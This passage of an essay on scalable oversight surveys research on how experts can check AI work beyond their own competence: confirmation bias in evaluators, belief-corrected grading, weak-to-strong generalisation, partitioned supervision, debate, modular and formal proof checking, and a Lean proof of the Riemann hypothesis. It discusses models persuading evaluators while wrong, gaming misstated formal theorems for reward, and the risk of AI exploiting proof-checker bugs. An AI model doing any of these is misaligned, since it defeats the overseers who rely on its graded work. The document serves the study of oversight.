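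Even with these savings, human experts would be expensive. Three more rounds of 1,500 judgements would bring the smallest fine-tuning run to 7,500, which would cost $1.5 million at half an hour per judgement and $400 an hour. The study also covers only two tasks, with one or two runs per method, and its expert was more capable than the model in training. New judgements make the proxy agree with the expert again, but if the expert cannot see an error, each new round trains the model on that error again.

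### When checkers read the answer first

Judges make mistakes of their own, but an answer can also mislead them. Earlier research found that training on human approval can make models better at convincing evaluators who lack time or expertise, even when the models' answers are wrong.

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies in which people had to decide whether an AI's answer was right. The questions were about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language, and few participants knew these subjects. Each question had two possible answers. The AI was right 75% of the time, but participants knew only that it was usually, not always, right.

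In the first study, 192 people answered questions alone and then again after talking to the AI. Their accuracy rose from about 56% to 71%, but they would have done better still by accepting the AI's answers. Some of them also read AI-written arguments for both options. The arguments made no difference overall, although they helped when the AI was wrong.

In the second study, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer to each of 48 questions and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The research made them more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including in a group that earned $15 for every correct verdict. Recchia and colleagues think participants may have grown more confident whenever they found support for any of the AI's claims. Such support is easy to find because a wrong answer can contain many true statements.

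The freelancers were not experts, and a cardiologist reading about chest pain would probably be harder to mislead. But when a model's work goes beyond what the cardiologist can check, they are in much the same position as the freelancers, judging a plausible answer from a source that is usually right.

If everyone on a panel reads the same AI answer, they may make the same mistakes. The freelancers ended up 73–74% accurate. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, were also right 73% of the time, and two of them beat all 106 freelancers, though ten is a small group. If 11 people are each right 73% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 95% of the time. If all 11 adopt the AI's answer, their majority is right only as often as the AI, which is 75% of the time, and the same would be true of 1,000 people.

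A developer could therefore have some experts commit to their own answer before seeing the model's. This is practical for a diagnosis but less so for a long proof, where the expert may not have an answer of their own.

### Correcting for what the checker believed

A developer who knows how a checker was misled may still be able to use the grade. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, start from an early experiment where a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, so their approval rewarded the wrong behaviour. A developer who knew what the evaluators believed could have treated their approval as a reward for grasping instead.

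In their theory, a person values certain features of an output and grades it by the features they believe it has:

grade = sum of (believed amount of each feature × value of that feature)

true value = sum of (actual amount of each feature × value of that feature)

Suppose a cardiologist grades answers for a correct diagnosis and a clear explanation. The cardiologist gives a 7 to an answer that seems to have both and a 2 to one that seems to have only the clear explanation, so the diagnosis is worth 5. If the developer then learns that the first answer's diagnosis was wrong, it can cut the reward from 7 to 2 without asking the cardiologist to grade the answer again.

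This fails if the cardiologist's beliefs vary too little. If every clear answer seems correct and every unclear one seems wrong, the developer can learn from the grades only that the two features are worth 7 together. Values of 5 and 2 would fit, as would 1 and 6. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the beliefs vary enough to cover every combination of features that can occur. They also show that the developer doesn't need to know the beliefs exactly, as long as its model of them is flexible enough to represent the real ones and is free of ambiguity. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a language model, but have not tested the idea.

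The correction also requires the developer to know what the output contains. A robot simulator provides this information by recording where the hand is, but if a proof has a gap that no expert can see, the developer doesn't know about it either.

### Students that outperform their teachers

A model does not always copy the mistakes in its training labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the original 2023 finding, in which a model at the level of GPT-4 learned only from the labels of one at the level of GPT-2. The stronger model performed well above the weaker one, recovering a substantial part of the performance gap between them. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation. If it also holds when people teach models more capable than themselves, expert feedback could be useful even where the experts are often wrong.

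How useful flawed labels are for training depends on the kind of error. Suppose 1,000 proofs all apply a theorem while ignoring one of its conditions. A careless labeller correctly marks 800 of them invalid but, through random slips, marks the other 200 valid. A model that looks for a common pattern will learn that such proofs are invalid, and will be right on all 1,000. Now suppose the labeller has never heard of the condition and marks every proof valid. The model will then learn the labeller's mistake, because the labels repeat it consistently.

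The model may already know about the condition from its earlier training, and stopping early can preserve that knowledge. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) shows that, in a simplified setting with plentiful data, a strong model corrects its teacher's labels early on, but training for too long can make it worse. The developer still needs a way to tell when to stop.

Li and Cai (2026) show in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that a simple student, such as a reward model that trains only a final linear layer on top of a fixed network, filters out the teachers' errors that it cannot represent and inherits the rest in full. In one of their examples, the teachers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on which kind of error is larger. On this account, making the student more capable both helps and hurts, because it can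 then represent more of the rules that experts follow, including the mistaken ones.

The result also affects how a developer should weight its experts, because the weights that minimise the experts' combined error can be far from the best weights for teaching the student. An expert whose large errors the student filters out may teach it better than a more accurate expert whose small errors it learns. The developer cannot find the right weights from the experts' disagreements alone, since an error that all the experts share leaves those disagreements unchanged. Li and Cai show that some correct labels can supply the missing information, and that the number needed depends on how many experts there are and how they differ, not on the size of the student's representation.

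Bias can make the method fail even with unlimited labels. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied teachers that had learned from data in which one group was rare. With enough labels, the student always beat its teacher if the group was equally rare in the student's data, but if the proportions differed, the student could fail to improve however many labels it had. A panel of doctors who trained on one population and grade advice for another might cause a similar problem.

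Recent practical results are mixed. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to teach a model with 4 billion which of two chat answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and closed 23% of the performance gap between the teacher and a student trained on correct labels. A team of AI agents then closed 97% of the gap in five days, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also worked on mathematics and code.

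But when the researchers tried another of the agents' leading methods on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was only half a point, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues suspect they did not draw out enough of what the larger model knew. The 97% also depended on information a developer would lack on unsolved problems. The agents never saw the correct labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score calculated from those labels, so they could see which methods to keep.

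## How experts can supervise work that none of them can check alone

Reputation weights change how much each expert's verdict counts, but every expert still has to judge the whole answer. If a patient's symptoms could come from the heart, the lungs or the nerves, there may be no specialist who can confirm the diagnosis alone. A developer can instead give each expert a smaller task, such as ruling out one disease, checking one objection, judging one part of a proof, or confirming that a theorem's formal statement matches the intended theorem.

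### Ruling out wrong answers

A cardiologist who cannot identify a patient's disease may still be sure that it is not heart disease. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) shows how to measure a model's accuracy from such judgements. Each question has K possible answers, and each answer belongs to one specialist's field. The developer picks a specialist at random and asks whether the correct answer lies in their field. The developer learns the correct answer if the specialist says yes, and otherwise rules out one option.

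Let A be the model's accuracy, and consider only the questions where the specialist said no. If the model's answer is right, a reliable specialist never rules it out. If it is wrong, it is one of K − 1 wrong options, and the specialist is equally likely to have ruled out any of them. Therefore

rate at which specialists rule out the model's answer = (1 − A) / (K − 1)

and so

A = 1 − (K − 1) × rate

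If each question has four options and specialists rule out the model's answer on 12% of questions, its accuracy is 1 − 3 × 0.12, or 64%. Nobody needs to know the correct answers to calculate this. In 100 questions, the model gets 36 wrong, and the specialists happen to rule out its answer on 12 of those, or a third.

The estimate is noisier than one based on known answers, so the developer needs 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many questions to make it equally precise.

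| Options per question | Model's accuracy | Ruled-out options worth 100 known answers |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 323 |
| 4 | 64% | 413 |
| 4 | 30% | 767 |
| 16 | 64% | 2,288 |
| 16 | 20% | 7,100 |

Yin and colleagues tested the method on medical abstracts sorted by type of disease and on Japanese companies' financial reports sorted into 16 industries. The table shows estimates of a language model's accuracy, in percent, with the typical standard deviation after each.

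| Test | Known answers only | Ruled-out options only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical abstracts | 70.4 ± 1.0 | 68.8 ± 1.1 | 69.7 ± 0.7 |
| 496 company reports | 19.4 ± 7.1 | 10.8 ± 16.5 | 18.0 ± 6.5 |
| 3,269 company reports | 21.7 ± 2.9 | 26.6 ± 5.9 | 22.6 ± 2.6 |

The method worked well on the medical abstracts. On the smaller set of company reports, the standard deviation was larger than the estimate, because there were many options and the model was usually wrong. In all of these tests, a program rather than real specialists created the judgements from the known answers, so they contained no mistakes.

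Real specialists would make some mistakes. If each one wrongly rejected 5% of the cases that belong to their field, the estimate in the four-option example would fall from 64% to about 61%, which a developer could probably tolerate.

A biased choice of options does more damage. Suppose specialists choose which option to rule out, and they pick the most tempting wrong one, which the model is also likely to choose. If they rule out half of its 36 wrong answers instead of a third, the rate rises to 18% and the estimate falls to 46%. If they rule out only absurd options that the model never picks, the estimate is 100%. The developer must therefore assign the questions at random, but many contractors now claim whichever tasks they can get.

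Yin and colleagues also used these judgements to improve AI systems. They ran two programs, ADAS and AFlow, which repeatedly generate new workflows for a language model and use the workflows' scores to guide the search. Using scores based only on ruled-out options, both programs found workflows that beat hand-designed ones on medical abstracts, mathematics and graduate-level science. The model's parameters did not change, so this is only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning.

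It is also unclear how much the correction formula helped. On medical abstracts, ADAS reached 67.8% accuracy with the formula and 61.6% with the uncorrected share of answers that specialists had not ruled out. On the science questions, its accuracy fell from 47.2% to 42.4% with the formula. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to the formula amplifying noise. But the formula amplifies the differences between workflows by the same factor, so it doesn't change their ranking. The results must differ because the programs respond to the size of the scores, or by chance.

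The specialists' judgments give only weak information for rewarding individual answers. In the example, specialists rule out 12 of the 100 answers, and 64 of the remaining 88 are right. A remaining answer therefore has a 73% chance of being right, up from 64% before the review. To settle a single question, the developer would have to keep asking specialists until one of them confirmed an answer or only one option remained.

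Reputation weights matter little here, because one specialist decides each question and there is no vote to weight. Credentials still matter for matching specialists to options, and seed questions can measure how often a specialist wrongly says no. The developer also needs someone to list the options. If the patient has two diseases, or one that is not on the list, the estimate will be wrong even if every specialist answers honestly.

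### Giving the judge a critic

A reviewer can't check a long computer program by ruling out a short list of options. In debate, a model attacks the answer and a judge decides whether the attack succeeds. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether debate helps a weaker judge decide which answers deserve a reward. AI models played every part, and the weaker judge stood in for an expert who knows less than the model under review.

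A strong model first proposes an answer and argues for it. The same model then acts as a critic and either agrees or disagrees with the answer. The judge sees the problem, the answer and the arguments, and decides whether the answer is correct. The main comparison was with consultancy, in which the proposer argues for its answer and there is no critic. In another version, the judge saw only the answer. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers, so the researchers could check the judge's decisions.

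The metric for the judge was macro-F1, which averages one score for recognising correct answers and another for recognising incorrect ones. If 60% of answers are correct, a judge that approves everything is right 60% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 37.5%.

The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict in the transcripts the researchers reviewed.

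| Strong model and judge | Task | Gain over consultancy (points) | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

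The first three gains are statistically significant and the last two are not. The gain depends partly on the wording of the judge's instructions. With simpler instructions, the first pairing gained only 7.3 points.

In the three successful pairings, the judge's approval rate for wrong answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. This improvement is useful for training because approving a wrong answer trains the model to repeat the mistake. On code, a second consultant who also argued for the answer did not produce the same benefit.

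Debate failed in the two pairings of critic and judge where the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. In both, the judge also did less checking once the critic had spoken. Elasky and colleagues found that the judge summarised the critic's objection as testimony instead of treating it as a claim to verify. Because the two problems occurred together, the experiment cannot show whether either alone would make debate fail.

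Where debate worked, the judge's macro-F1 was within three points of the critic's, so a developer could have used the critic's verdicts directly and done about as well. A separate judge would be more valuable if the critic might be dishonest, but these critics were free to argue for whichever side they believed.

Rebuttals made almost no difference to the verdicts. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening arguments reached the same verdict as those who saw the full debate on 94–99% of answers. A single critique also takes a human expert much less time to read than a long exchange.

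Human experts may not benefit as these judges did. In the study by Recchia and colleagues, AI-written arguments for both sides did not change people's accuracy overall. Elasky and colleagues describe earlier experiments in which debate helped more when the judge could not see a passage that the debaters could quote than when the judge could see everything. Those experiments did not use the judge's verdicts to train a model.

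An expert judge still has to decide whether the objection holds. If the critic gives an input on which a program fails, any competent programmer can check the objection by running the program on that input, whatever their reputation. But an expert who cannot check the objection can only choose which side to believe. The developer would then be relying again on the track records of the critic and the expert.

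### Splitting a proof into parts

An objection is easier to check if it concerns one short step. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, have a language model rewrite a proof as a series of modules before anyone looks for errors. Each module states its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them in ordinary mathematical language. It also lists the other modules it relies on, and these dependencies may not form a loop, since that would make the proof circular.

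The language model then checks each module separately. When a module relies on another, the model assumes that the other is correct but has to check that its premises hold wherever the proof uses it. A further step separates serious errors from typos and produces a verdict. The developer can run the process several times and reject the proof if any run finds an error, which catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

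One of the researchers' examples is an attempt at a problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. An early part of the proof showed that a set could not contain both a number and its negative. A later part treated this as proof that all the nonzero numbers in the set had the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first claim but not the second. In a long proof, a reader may remember an earlier result as stronger than it was, but the module puts the result's exact wording next to the step that uses it.

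The hardest test used 16 AI-written proofs from First Proof's second batch, in which referees had identified 24 errors. GPT-5.5 looked for errors using the modular method and, for comparison, by checking the original proof directly. In a single run, the modular method found 66% of the errors (about 16) and the direct method found 54% (about 13). With both methods, about three-quarters of the objections matched an error that the referees had reported. Repeated runs raised the modular method's share of errors found to 71% but barely changed the direct method's.

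A difference of about three errors is small. The test also left out harder cases, because Barkallah and colleagues kept only proofs that the referees unanimously judged either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. The modular method again did better in a larger test on 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later corrected 109 errors. It found more errors with fewer false alarms, but even after eight runs both methods missed roughly 40% of the errors.

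These error rates are acceptable for a referee's assistant but risky for a reward, because training can favour whatever errors the program overlooks.

The researchers gave every module to a language model, but a developer could give the modules to human specialists. Suppose a proof draws on five subfields and contains one wrong step. Five specialists who each read the whole proof might vote four to one that it is valid, because only one of them understands that step. If each specialist instead judges only the parts in their own field, and the proof fails when any part fails, that one specialist's objection is enough to reject it.

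That rule also makes false alarms more damaging. If a proof has 20 parts and specialists wrongly reject 2% of valid parts, they will reject 33% of valid proofs (1 − 0.98²⁰). A second specialist should therefore check every rejected part. If the two disagree, weighting their judgments by accuracy in that subfield could help, but a counterexample or a missing argument would settle the matter better.

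Somebody must also confirm that the modules match the original proof and that the final module proves the right theorem. Barkallah and colleagues have a language model compare the two versions. An unfaithful translation can repair a real error or introduce a new one, so a developer could instead train the model to write its proofs in modules from the start.

### Formal proof

A checker can miss an error even in a short module. In *The Shape of Math To Come*, Kontorovich (2025) imagines an AI that writes 100 mathematics papers a day, 99 of them correct. A mathematician who wanted to build on them would have to read all 100 and might still miss the error. Kontorovich would prefer an AI that wrote ten papers a year with formal proofs, as long as mathematicians could read the formal statements.

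*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been "exhaustively checked at the level of the foundations of math". Lean is the most popular language among mathematicians for writing such proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof. Proofs in Lean can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems.

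Writing formal proofs used to take too long for most research. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 person-years. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had produced in 11 days. Barkallah and colleagues designed their method for mathematics that is too difficult to formalise, and the amount of such mathematics is shrinking quickly.

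The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but people still have to check that the statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about learning Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b and c when n is at least 3. Lean's natural numbers include zero, however, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A model asked to prove or disprove this statement could disprove it in one line and earn a full reward without learning anything about Fermat's theorem.

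Sometimes the formal statement is correct but is not the paper's main result. In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary. A training program that rewarded any code that compiled would have counted all of these as successes.

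### The Riemann hypothesis

The most prominent test of this approach came on 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Anthropic's Claude. The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files. Reading it at one line per second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days.

*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reproduces the one-line statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor a negative even number, then the real part of s is 1/2.

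Checking even this line takes some expertise. The zeta function has no value at s = 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one, and the statement excludes that point. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes a project to build the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib, including a formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis.

The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They had established four things:

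- Experts in Lean and number theory had carefully vetted Mathlib's statement of the hypothesis.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proved was exactly Mathlib's statement.
- Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Using several checkers guards against shared error in a way that is hard to achieve with experts, because a false proof would have to exploit a flaw in every checker. AI models had become very good at finding bugs, and people had found several in Lean's kernel and other checkers during 2026, so such exploits were a real concern. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes the origin of one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof. That checker comes with a formal proof, based on standard set theory, that it can never accept a false proof.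 Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless somebody had asked it to.

Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports a separate check, run on computers at the University of Waterloo, that also found no errors. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, again written with Claude. It proves the same statements, and by the next day it had passed all of Rubinstein's checks, including those by six kernels.

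Mathematicians therefore knew that the proof was correct before they understood it. By 22 November, Rubinstein had written a 265-page draft guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still relied on 13 claims that it did not prove. A developer that wants its model to write proofs people can learn from still needs mathematicians to judge the explanations, and they may reasonably disagree about what makes an explanation clear.

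Reputation weights have almost no role in judging whether a formalized proof is correct. A proof that the kernel rejects fails however eminent its supporters are, and an unknown student who finds a mistake in the formal statement can show everyone the line. Reputation matters more when the statement is too long for most people to check. The AI company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions outside Mathlib. Xena's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases in the classification. Until people check them, outsiders can only trust whoever vouches for them. Even in this case, the developer would do better to divide the definitions among specialists than to hold a weighted vote on all 5,600 lines.

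### Fields without a formal check

Most of the work for which developers hire experts has no equivalent of the proof checker Lean. A computer can confirm that a drug dose follows from a patient's weight and a published formula, but not that the formula suits the patient. Nor can it confirm that a specification describes what users need, even when it can prove that the software meets that specification. The same limit applies to legal advice, experimental design, policy analysis and creative writing, where the main question is usually whether the premises are true or the result is good.

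The other three methods might still help in these fields, but the evidence is thin. Elasky and colleagues suggest that a critic could point out a hidden assumption in a scientific proposal, but say their experiments do not test this. Barkallah and colleagues expect modular checking to work for arguments in the empirical sciences, but have tried it only on mathematics. Yin and colleagues suggest asking the engineers responsible for each part of a product to rule out that part as the source of a fault.

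Splitting up the work would at least show which parts need weighted opinions. In a legal memo, a database search can confirm that a cited case exists, and a calculation can confirm the filing deadline. A lawyer in the right specialty can read the case to see whether it supports the memo's claim. Good lawyers differ on whether a court will accept the argument, so the developer would need to combine their predictions. It could ask each lawyer for a probability and weight the answers by how accurately each lawyer forecast cases that courts have since decided, much as Cooke's method weights experts by their answers to seed questions. Forecasting records can't settle how much risk the client should take, because that depends on values.
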